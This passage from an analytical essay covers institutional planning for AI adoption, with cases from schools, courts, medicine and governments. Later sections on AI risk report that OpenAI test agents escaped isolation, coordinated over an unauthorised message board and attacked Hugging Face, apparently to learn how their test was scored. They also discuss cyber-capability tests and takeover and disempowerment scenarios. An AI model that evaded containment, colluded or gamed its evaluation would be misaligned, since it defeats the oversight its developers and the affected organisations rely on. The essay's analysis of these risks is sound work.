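- At 82.7 per cent, it is ln(0.827 / 0.173) ≈ 1.56.

The difference is 3.83. If the two dates are about 1.75 years apart, the growth rate r is 3.83 / 1.75, or roughly 2.2 a year. Suppose AI use grows at this rate at a college that starts work on a policy when 10 per cent of its students use AI.

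| Time taken to finish the policy | Share of students using AI by then |
|---|---|
| 6 months | 25% |
| 1 year | 50% |
| 18 months | 75% |
| 2 years | 90% |

A committee that takes two years will have planned for a small group of early users, and its rules will apply to nearly everyone.

The calculation is less precise than it looks in the table. It describes one selective college, where 26.8 per cent of students responded to the survey. A separate student-run survey in spring 2025 found similar use, 85.2 per cent, which makes the final figure more credible but not the earlier ones, which depend on students' memories. The remembered dates also fit the logistic curve imperfectly. They imply that adoption reached about 37 per cent in autumn 2023 and 57 per cent the following spring, and that the biggest jump came in the last term, when a logistic curve would have been flattening. Some students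 may have answered "this semester" because they couldn't remember when they started.

The assumed ceiling on adoption matters less. If it is 90 per cent, the same two figures give a growth rate of about 2.6, and 86 per cent of students are using AI when the two-year policy takes effect, instead of 90 per cent.

How often students used AI is a more serious qualification. Nearly 24 per cent used it only a few times a term, and about 37 per cent used it every week or more. Growth can also be much slower elsewhere. Among American workers, use at work rose by only about 7 percentage points in the two years to August 2026, so an employer who began a two-year policy in 2024 would not have been overtaken in the same way. But that employer would still have started late, because a third of workers were already using the tools.

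### New York's schools change course twice

In January 2023 New York City's schools put ChatGPT on a list of restricted websites. Schools could still request access, and pupils could use it on their own phones. In May David Banks, then the schools chancellor, wrote in *ChatGPT caught NYC schools off guard* that "knee-jerk fear" had overlooked what the technology could do for pupils and teachers. He promised a toolkit and examples of good use. The University of Hong Kong also changed its policy. It banned AI tools from coursework in February 2023, and by that September it was offering students free access.

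The New York restriction was easy to reverse, as Collingridge would have advised. The larger problem was that the city had no policy to replace it. The New York City Department of Education (2026) did not publish preliminary guidance until 24 March 2026. Parents and teachers complained that it did too little to limit AI, and the new chancellor, Kamar Samuels, admitted, "We missed the mark" (Chalkbeat, *NYC Chancellor Kamar Samuels pledges stronger AI guardrails*, 2026). Chalkbeat reported that officials postponed the final version in June after receiving nearly 6,500 comments. In July Samuels asked schools to stop buying software until the rules were ready (Chalkbeat, *Kamar Samuels asks NYC schools to pause software purchases*, 2026).

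On 2 September, eight days before the start of the school year, New York City announced a one-year ban on generative AI for pupils up to eighth grade, roughly age 14. The ban covers nearly 600,000 children. *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use. Will Other Districts Follow?* (Klein, 2026) describes a growing national movement for such limits. Los Angeles had also blocked ChatGPT in the first months after the tool's release.

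New York City's new policy on AI in schools is better designed than the 2023 restriction. Hidalgo (2026) explains in *NYC's DOE AI Ban?* that officials will re-examine all software in the school system. High schools may try five vetted tools, with at most 50,000 pupils in total and five classes per school. Teachers may use AI to plan lessons and translate, but not to grade work or counsel a child in crisis. A committee will report back.

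The ban's weakest point is that its effect will be hard to measure. Chalkbeat's *NYC's new school AI ban explained* (2026) reports that officials have admitted they have little hard data on how much AI the schools use. Without a figure for September 2026, the committee will struggle to say in a year whether the ban reduced AI use. The city is disabling AI features in 38 programs, but Samuels told the radio station WNYC that there may be others, because companies add AI to existing products through updates. Gould's *NYC students face AI ban in new school year* (2026) also quotes Michael Mulgrew, the head of the teachers' union, who objects to making individual teachers find out whether their software complies.

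Evidence suggests that many students would obey a ban on AI, although people often assume they would ignore it. At Middlebury, 52.5 per cent of students said they would be likely to use AI if they could do so freely, and 13.3 per cent if the college banned it. Each student answered both questions, which may have exaggerated the contrast, so Contractor and Reyes also cite an experiment that assigned each student one policy at random. In that experiment, a ban reduced intended use by 20.7 percentage points among men and 37.2 among women. Both studies measured intentions, and behaviour under a real ban could differ. If students did as they said, a ban would deter many of them but widen the gap between those who obey and those who don't.

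Colleges could also start with cheaper steps, such as clarifying their rules on AI and telling students which tools they already have. Middlebury has no college-wide AI policy and leaves the rules to departments and teachers. In the survey, 19 per cent of students found their courses' rules unclear. The college gave every student free access to Microsoft's Copilot, but only 10 per cent knew they had it.

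### Invented cases in court

In March 2023, about three months after ChatGPT's release, lawyers for a passenger suing the airline Avianca filed a brief in a New York federal court that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. In June, Judge P. Kevin Castel fined them and their firm $5,000. The American Bar Association issued its first formal ethics opinion on generative AI in July 2024, 16 months after the filing.

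The judge didn't need a new rule, because lawyers already had a duty to check what they submit. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, proposed a special rule on AI in late 2023 and dropped it the following year after lawyers objected. This somewhat weakens the case for early planning, since a well-written old rule covered a tool that nobody had foreseen when the rule was written.

The old rule settled who was to blame for fake citations but did not stop them. In June 2025 the High Court in London considered a homeless man's claim against the borough of Haringey, in which his barrister had cited five cases that did not exist. English lawyers had already had official guidance on AI for more than a year, and the court said that guidance alone was not enough. By the end of 2025, a public database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin listed hundreds of such incidents worldwide.

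Courts could use software to check that the cases cited in every filing exist before a judge reads it. Looking up a case takes seconds. The check would catch invented cases but miss real ones that a chatbot has summarised wrongly, so lawyers would still have to read what they cite.

### Doctors and the Utah pilot

Charlotte Blease and colleagues surveyed 1,006 British general practitioners in February 2024 and found that one in five had used generative AI in their clinical work. Of those, 28 per cent had used it to suggest possible diagnoses. NHS England published guidance on AI note-taking software 14 months later, in April 2025, but that guidance would be little help to a doctor who wants to ask a chatbot about a rash. Some American doctors, such as Scott Alexander, also consult chatbots without involving their hospitals.

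Utah tried the opposite order and wrote the supervision before the use began. On 5 October 2026 the state started a pilot in which an AI from the company Nolla Health can issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. Becker's Hospital Review describes the stages in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026):

1. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it takes effect.
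2. Up to the 500th patient, a physician reviews the decisions afterwards.
3. From then on, a physician checks a weekly sample.

The pilot is two months old, so it is too early to judge its results, but we can work out what each stage can detect. If the AI makes a serious mistake in one prescription out of 20, the chance that none of the first 100 patients receives one is about 0.6 per cent (0.95^100), so the physicians would almost certainly notice. If it makes one in 1,000 prescriptions, there is a 90 per cent chance that the mistake doesn't appear among the first 100 patients and a 61 per cent chance that it doesn't appear among the first 500. Detecting it would then depend on the weekly sample, and a physician who checks 20 prescriptions a week needs almost a year to check 1,000.

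Staged review therefore suits tasks where rare mistakes do limited harm. Utah's choice of task helps limit the harm, because the AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. The same three stages would be a poor way to introduce an AI that prescribes blood thinners. A clean record over 500 patients could also make later reviewers careless, just as safe shuttle flights reassured NASA's engineers.

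### Governments that plan for more use

Some governments want to speed up adoption. China's State Council published its "AI Plus" plan in August 2025, setting targets of more than 70 per cent penetration for AI agents and AI-equipped devices by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. The European Commission's Apply AI strategy, published that October, directs about €1 billion towards adoption in industry and public services, including training and advice for small firms.

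Use has grown quickly in both places, but little of that growth can be credited to the plans, because most of it came before them. The China Internet Network Information Center counted 249 million users of generative AI in December 2024, 515 million in June 2025 and 602 million that December. The country therefore added 266 million users in the first half of 2025 and 87 million in the second half, when the plan appeared. The plan is unlikely to have caused the slowdown, since the people easiest to win over had probably joined already. In the EU, the share of firms with ten or more staff that use AI rose from 13.5 per cent in 2024 to 20 per cent in 2025, according to Eurostat, but firms answered the 2025 survey before the strategy existed.

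A fair test would compare firms that received help with similar firms that did not. It would also measure more than the number of users. An official with a target of 70 per cent adoption can count every new phone with a built-in assistant, even if the owner never uses it. Even an honest count would not show whether people check the output or know what to do when it is wrong.

### What a plan contains

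These cases suggest six parts of a plan that an ordinary institution could write in a few weeks. For a housing office with a hundred staff, they might look like this:

| Part | What the office does |
|---|---|
| Measurement | Asks staff anonymously, twice a year, which tasks they used AI for last week and for how long, and samples outgoing data |
| Unsanctioned use | Lets staff report the tools they already use without punishment, and forbids residents' files in any tool it hasn't approved |
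| Staged oversight | Has a colleague check every AI-drafted letter about eviction, and one in ten about repairs |
| Training | Gives staff an hour with real letters that contain planted mistakes |
| Fallback | Keeps its old templates and works without AI for one day every quarter |
| Review date | Looks at the whole plan again in six months |

The survey has to be anonymous because people who fear punishment will hide what they do. Sampling the data reveals use they still don't mention, which is how Eindhoven discovered its leak. New York's experience suggests basing the rules on information and consequences. A list of forbidden products goes out of date whenever a supplier adds a chatbot to a program staff already have, whereas a rule such as "no residents' files" still applies to the new feature. The office also has to offer an approved tool and make sure people know about it, which Middlebury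 largely failed to do.

By checking one letter in ten, an office can learn more than any single clerk learns from her own work. Suppose the staff send 1,000 letters a week about repairs, and one in 200 contains a serious mistake. A colleague who checks 100 of them each week has a 39 per cent chance of finding at least one mistake in the first week and an 87 per cent chance within four weeks. These figures assume that she recognises a mistake when she sees one, which is the purpose of the training.

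Institutions are most likely to neglect a fallback plan for losing an AI tool, because they don't need it until the tool is gone. In March 2024 the Los Angeles school district launched a chatbot called Ed, built by a start-up named AllHere. Within three months the company had run out of money and furloughed most of its staff, and the district switched the chatbot off. Governments can also cut off access. Riso (2026), in *Who benefits from AI depends on how it is governed*, points to an American order restricting Anthropic's most advanced models, which showed Europeans that they could lose access overnight. If a housing office relies on AI to save 240 hours a week, and each complaint takes four hours to handle, losing the tool would put the office 60 complaints further behind every week.

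How often the office should review the plan depends on how fast AI use is growing. At Middlebury's rate, use rises from 10 to 25 per cent in six months, so a yearly review would come too late. A yearly review is enough where use has levelled off at around 40 per cent. Use can still change abruptly between scheduled reviews, so the office should also review the plan early if the hours that staff spend with AI double between two surveys.

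### Reforming the institution as well as its rules

All six parts take the institution more or less as it is. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan think this is too little, and in November 2026 they founded the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab (STABL) to work on the problem. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor and colleagues sort opinion by whether people take AI's power to transform society seriously and whether they take the obstacles to that transformation seriously.

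Kapoor and colleagues think many heads of AI companies expect superintelligence to remove every obstacle. In their view, some of the industry's fiercest critics share that assumption and so concentrate on slowing the technology down. Other people see the obstacles but treat existing professions and procedures as fixed, and try to protect them. Kapoor and colleagues grant that slowing change "can buy valuable time", but they object when preservation becomes the goal, citing bans on legal advice from AI as an example.

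Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their main example. An optimist says that AI will soon cure most diseases. A sceptic answers that new drugs have to go through clinical trials, which take years however quickly AI finds promising compounds. Kapoor and colleagues agree with the sceptic about the delay but ask whether trials have to take so long. For example, researchers might do some of the testing in computer simulations, and regulators might change what they require. Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* similarly argues that earlier technologies needed large investments in institutions to succeed.

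If replies to tenants in the housing office wait for a manager's signature, clerks could settle small claims themselves while the manager checks a sample. That change would help tenants even if the office never bought an AI tool.

STABL has published an agenda but has not yet produced any reforms, so there is little evidence on whether it can find changes that are both fast and safe. Some delays protect people, as American hospitals showed when they installed sepsis software without outside review. The proposal is also in slight tension with the normal technology view. Narayanan and Kapoor predict slow effects largely because institutions change slowly, so if their reforms succeed, AI's effects should arrive sooner than they forecast.

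### Readiness without promotion

Critics of early planning can point to a long record of waste. *GenAI is Normal Edtech*, an essay by a teacher, lists classroom technologies that companies promised would transform teaching, from the automatic teaching machines of the 1920s to Edmodo, a "Facebook for schools" that closed in 2022. The essay estimates that a school system might need 10 to 20 years to work out how to use AI well. If so, a school that commits to one approach in the second year will probably choose badly.

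South Korea's government introduced AI textbooks in March 2025. By August, after complaints about errors and extra work, parliament had taken away their status as official textbooks. The news site Rest of World put the government's spending at more than 1.2 trillion won, or about 850 million dollars.

Collingridge used the term "hedging circle" for the way planners can fall into this trap while believing they are being careful. Genus and Stirling illustrate it with electricity. Planners forecast high demand and build power stations just in case. Consumers get used to plentiful power and use more of it, so the forecast appears to have been right. A company can do the same with AI. It expects everybody to use a chatbot, buys a licence for every employee and tells managers to make sure the licences get used. A year later, high use seems to justify the purchase.

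These are good arguments against promotion, meaning attempts to increase use through targets, subsidies or orders from managers. They are much weaker against readiness, meaning the ability to cope with whatever use occurs. One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether the money would still have been well spent if people gave up the tool next year. Licences for everyone would be a loss, but an office would still benefit from having learned where its residents' files go and how to correct a wrong letter. New York City prepared in this way in July 2026, when it stopped buying software products until it could assess them.

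Preparing also takes fairly little staff time. Suppose the plan takes the housing office 150 hours in its first year, and dealing with a serious leak would take 2,000. The plan saves as much time as it takes, on average, if it lowers the chance of a leak that year by 7.5 percentage points. That seems achievable for an office whose staff already paste letters into public chatbots. An office where nobody uses AI could spend a few hours on the survey and leave the rest of the plan for later.

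An institution can avoid getting stuck with a poor AI tool by paying extra for a contract it can end early. For example, a licence might cost €20 per person a month on a three-year contract, or €30 with a month's notice. For a hundred people, the three-year contract costs €72,000 even if the office stops using the tool. The flexible one costs €3,000 a month, so it is cheaper if the office drops the tool in less than two years. AI products have changed so often since 2022 that many offices would be wise to pay the higher price.

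Preparing people for a tool can also encourage them to use it. Part of the higher daily use in Danish workplaces that encouraged chatbot use may have come from training alone. An office that wants to stay neutral can teach people when not to use the chatbot, and judge the training by how many planted mistakes they find rather than how many people log in.

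## Whether plans for ordinary adoption hold if change is abrupt

The housing office's plan would still help if hackers attacked the office or its AI supplier shut down overnight, because staff would know where their files are and how to work without the tool. It would not help if an AI company lost control of its own systems. Planning for ordinary adoption assumes that AI's effects grow with the number of people who use it. That assumption fails if a few powerful users can cause large effects, and planners could not foresee those effects from surveys of adoption.

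### Three adopters who could be enough

In his reply for AI Futures Project, Alexander says the use of AI matters most in AI laboratories, governments and militaries. Laboratories face little regulation, know the tools better than anyone, and can use a new model before the public can. Officials can change the rules for everyone else, and he cites a survey in which 51 per cent of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. In the summer of 2025 the US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies, more than a year earlier than forecast in AI 2027.

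The argument is most convincing for the laboratories, because their work is to produce better AI. The survey of government employees is weaker evidence, because it doesn't separate officials who use a chatbot to tidy up emails from those who ask it what the policy should be. There is hardly any public evidence about militaries, and Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly left them out of their original essay, so their view doesn't answer that part of the argument.

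A change among lawyers would barely show up in national figures, and one inside the AI laboratories wouldn't show up at all. Suppose the leading laboratories employ 20,000 people in the United States, or about one American worker in 8,000. If all of them went from never using AI to using it every working hour, the national share of working hours that involve AI would rise by about 0.01 percentage points.

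### Could AI research outrun institutions?

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explains why METR's estimate that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as before may understate how much AI is helping the researchers. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

A model's abilities depend on how much computing power a company uses to train it and on how good the training software is. Suppose each used to contribute half of the progress. If computing power grows no faster than before and total progress doubles, software has to contribute three times as much as it used to:

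(2 - 0.5) / 0.5 = 3

Researchers improve the software by running experiments, which take both research work and computing power. Cotra assumes the two matter equally, so progress rises with the square root of each. Tripling progress without more computing power would therefore take 3² = 9 times as much research work. Her range is 4 to 9 times, which she raises to roughly 10 because good ideas get harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally estimate about 12 times.

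The result depends heavily on the estimate she starts from. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on the analysis of the tests, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. At 1.4, the same calculation gives only about three times as much research work, before allowing for harder ideas.

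Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, adds that Anthropic commissioned the assessment and was about to sell shares to the public.

If the pace really has doubled, a committee that spends two years on a rule will see what used to be four years of progress in that time. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. *Lossy self-improvement* instead predicts that friction at each step will keep progress closer to linear than exponential, even as models become central to developing new ones. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, which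 supports Cotra's view, though a year is a short period to consider.

### Limits that better design can't remove

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that an AI system can't overcome external limits by improving its own design. Drug trials still take years, a law stays in force until legislators change it, and a data centre can't open until somebody connects it to the electricity grid.

In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July talk to AI researchers, Narayanan (2026) separates four things that people often confuse: AI that improves itself, AI that thinks like a person, AI that transforms the economy, and superintelligence. In his view, none implies any of the others. He thinks a company could build self-improving AI in its laboratory without immediately putting anyone out of work.

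His main example is software engineering, where he estimates that writing and correcting code was about a third of the job. The rest is deciding what to build and taking responsibility for the result. Even if AI did the coding instantly, a project would still take two-thirds as long, so engineers would finish projects at most 1.5 times as fast.

Alexander doubts that the outside limits are as fixed as this suggests. Self-driving cars needed two decades of practice on real roads, but a teenager can learn to drive passably in 10 or 20 hours. So the time real-world learning takes depends partly on the learner, and a better-designed AI might need far less. He also expects superintelligent systems to help laboratories persuade officials to cut red tape.

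He is probably right about learning, but even a faster learner would have to wait five years to find out whether patients survive that long. His point about red tape is more worrying, because legal limits, unlike physical ones, hold only while people are willing to enforce them. Criminals ignore legal limits anyway, and they can test hacking software on computers without needing patients or roads. Narayanan and Kapoor's reply is therefore much stronger for medicine and employment than for cyberattacks.

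They concede that self-improving AI would make their thesis more likely to be wrong, and they write that if they are wrong, they will probably be wrong "wholesale" rather than slightly. Institutions that rely on their view therefore need some protection in case it fails completely, because small corrections along the way may not be enough.

### A break-in, a test and an outage

Three events in 2026 give some idea of whether AI can do harm quickly while most people still use it slowly.

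In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had supposedly isolated, had been communicating through an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored.

Narayanan and Kapoor state in their guide that AI's risks arise when companies deploy it, not when they develop it. The break-in is a clear exception, because OpenAI's agents attacked another company during a test and no customer had to adopt anything first. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that OpenAI failed to contain its agents and that better control of AI is what they recommend, but no survey of adoption could have predicted the attack.

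On 1 December the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) described a sharp rise in what AI can do on its own. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. A model had first beaten AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended network only in April. Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the speed of progress surprised the institute.

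The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. But a typical run by the newer model cost only $168. Suppose a flaw affects 1,000 councils and 95 per cent of them fix it within a week. At that price, a criminal could attack the other 50 for $8,400. An attacker needs only one capable model to exploit any organisation that fixes the flaw late. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience now.

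Hurried repairs can do damage too. AI recently helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, and organisations rushed to fix them. On 17 November an internal network at the US National Security Agency went down. The director of national intelligence said that some systems had failed to restart after those repairs (quoted in Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*).

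That is the month's only large outage with a known link to AI. Four days earlier, a network fault had grounded flights across the United States for more than four hours. The government has seen no sign that the outages were connected or that an attack caused them. Microsoft said AI had not caused its outage.

These events support Alexander's view on harm but not yet on transformation. A few agents or one hurried repair can disrupt organisations that hardly use AI, long before the technology has spread through the economy. None of the three events changed how an economy or a government works. The outage also fits what Narayanan and Kapoor say about bottlenecks, because AI had sped up the search for flaws but people still had to install the repairs and restart the machines.

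### When no alarm sounds

AI could also spread as gradually as Narayanan and Kapoor expect and still leave people with little control, as the AI researcher Jan Kulveit and five co-authors argued in a 2025 paper, *Gradual Disempowerment*. They think institutions serve people partly because they depend on those people. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers, so people can put pressure on them by striking, refusing to fight or taking their money elsewhere. If AI does more of the work, institutions have less reason to do what people want.

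This can happen without any AI rebelling. Each company hands a little more work to AI because its competitors have, and each decision is sensible by itself. The changes also reinforce one another. For example, a government that collects most of its taxes from AI companies may listen to them more than to its voters.

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh makes a related distinction between decisive and accumulative risk. A decisive catastrophe is a single overwhelming event, such as a superintelligent system seizing control. An accumulative one builds up from smaller harms, including manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption, which weaken a society until it collapses under a shock it could once have absorbed.

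Countries that depend on oil revenue are a partial precedent. Their governments rely less on taxpayers, and many give citizens little say. Norway is an exception, probably because it was a stable democracy before it found oil. If the comparison holds, the institutions a country has before AI does most work matter a great deal.

A historical counterexample is that industrial countries gave far more people the vote in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, even as machines took over most heavy labour. But those machines still needed people to run them, and *Gradual Disempowerment* is about AI that would not. *AI is Not Normal Technology* similarly argues that a change can be slow and still be unlike any earlier one.

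The theory is hard to test because it predicts that nothing alarming will happen for a long time, so a calm year is not evidence for or against it. AI is involved in only about 5 per cent of American working hours, so the process is unlikely to have gone far. Better evidence would come from the share of national income that people earn by working, or from how often officials overrule an AI's recommendation.

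The housing office could miss such a change even if it followed its own plan. Suppose AI settles 10 per cent of complaints without a clerk, and this share grows by 15 per cent from one half-yearly survey to the next. After seven and a half years AI would settle about 80 per cent of complaints, but a rule that calls for an early review only when use doubles from one survey to the next would never have applied. The office would do better to set a fixed level in advance. If it chose 25 per cent, it would hold the review at the seventh survey, after three and a half years.

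### Policies that serve several views

Some policies make sense whichever of these futures arrives.

| Policy | If AI spreads slowly | If AI research speeds up abruptly | If people lose influence gradually |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness about AI research | Buyers can judge products | Outsiders learn early that progress is accelerating | People can see what values companies train into AI |
| Outside audits | Auditors find unreliable tools | Auditors test whether companies control their agents | Auditors check that people can still overrule AI |
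| Incident reporting | Others avoid the same mistake | Governments hear about near misses | One record shows how small harms add up |
| Government expertise | Officials write better rules | Officials can judge a company's warnings | The state depends less on AI companies' advice |
| Resilience | Organisations recover from errors and outages | Attacks do less damage, but a superintelligence might still win | Staff can still do the work themselves |

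In Asterisk, Narayanan and Kapoor joined three of the people behind AI 2027 in endorsing audits, openness and government expertise. All five also agreed that rapid AI improvement would be dangerous if it happened in secret, and that companies should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, meaning it may pursue goals its makers did not intend.

METR's work at Anthropic shows what an audit can currently do. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. The public would probably not have learned this from the company. Anthropic still decided which evidence the public could see, although METR was free to disclose that there were redactions. A law could let auditors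 show the full evidence to a government, but that would help only if the government employed people who could understand it.

### Spreading capable models or restricting them

Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with their critics about how to handle the most capable models. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they advise governments to build resilience and reject nonproliferation, which means limiting who can have powerful AI. They argue that restrictions would leave a few companies in control and create single points of failure. They also acknowledge that encouraging freely available models could release a superintelligence nobody can control.

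Alexander doubts that wide availability of AI makes a society more resilient. He asks whether a government could sanction a terrorist group faster in a world with a few large banks or one with thousands of cryptocurrencies. He adds that if the AI systems on both sides of a conflict were misaligned, the defenders' AI would not protect them. But he does not want to ban freely available models while leaving companies alone, because he expects the leading companies to reach dangerous capabilities first.

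AISI's results make the choice harder. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall one that thousands of people have downloaded. But defenders also need capable models to find flaws in their systems before criminals do. A reasonable compromise would be to give hospitals, power companies and software makers early access under supervision. That would help only if they could install fixes in time, and November's outage showed that this can be difficult.

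### Slowing research while speeding up use

A government could slow AI research while encouraging people to use AI. Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues propose this in a scenario called *AI 2040: Plan A*, which he explained in a podcast described by Rodriguez and Cox (2026). In the scenario, the United States and China verify that neither side is running an uncontrolled race to superintelligence, and companies publish their research. Other companies and countries catch up, so AI spreads more widely. Kokotajlo says it would be much better if AI companies automated other people's jobs first and their own last.

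He argues that verification would be feasible because about 99 per cent of the relevant computing power sits in large data centres. The politics are much harder, and the scenario puts the chance of such a deal at only 5 to 20 per cent. A more modest proposal would require companies to use 80 per cent of their computing power to serve customers and 20 per cent for research.

Narayanan has come closer to this position than his reputation suggests. In a September note, he wrote that people can stay in control as AI takes over more tasks, provided they still oversee the process at enough points. He thinks people could lose that control if AI improves itself fully autonomously, and he considers such self-improvement a better target for regulation than the amount of computing power a company uses. He and Kokotajlo could support the same rule, though they still disagree about how soon it will be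 needed.

The theory of gradual disempowerment is harder to reconcile with a policy of faster adoption. In Plan A, only 8 per cent of Americans still have paid work by the mid-2030s, and the rest live on a state dividend. They are rich by today's standards, but they can no longer strike, and they depend on a government that doesn't need their labour. Plan A spreads AI among many competing companies to limit the danger, which protects people from a monopoly but doesn't restore their bargaining power.

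In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) argue that people must retain "meaningful agency" and that this requires enough stability between rival powers. Keeping that agency would cost money even in an ordinary office. If clerks at a housing office spend 15 minutes reviewing each of 1,000 complaints a week, the office pays for 250 hours of work, or more than six full-time posts. A private landlord who leaves everything to AI avoids that cost and can charge less for managing the same flats. One office can't bear that cost for long if its competitors don't, so a rule requiring people to review certain decisions would have to apply to all of them.
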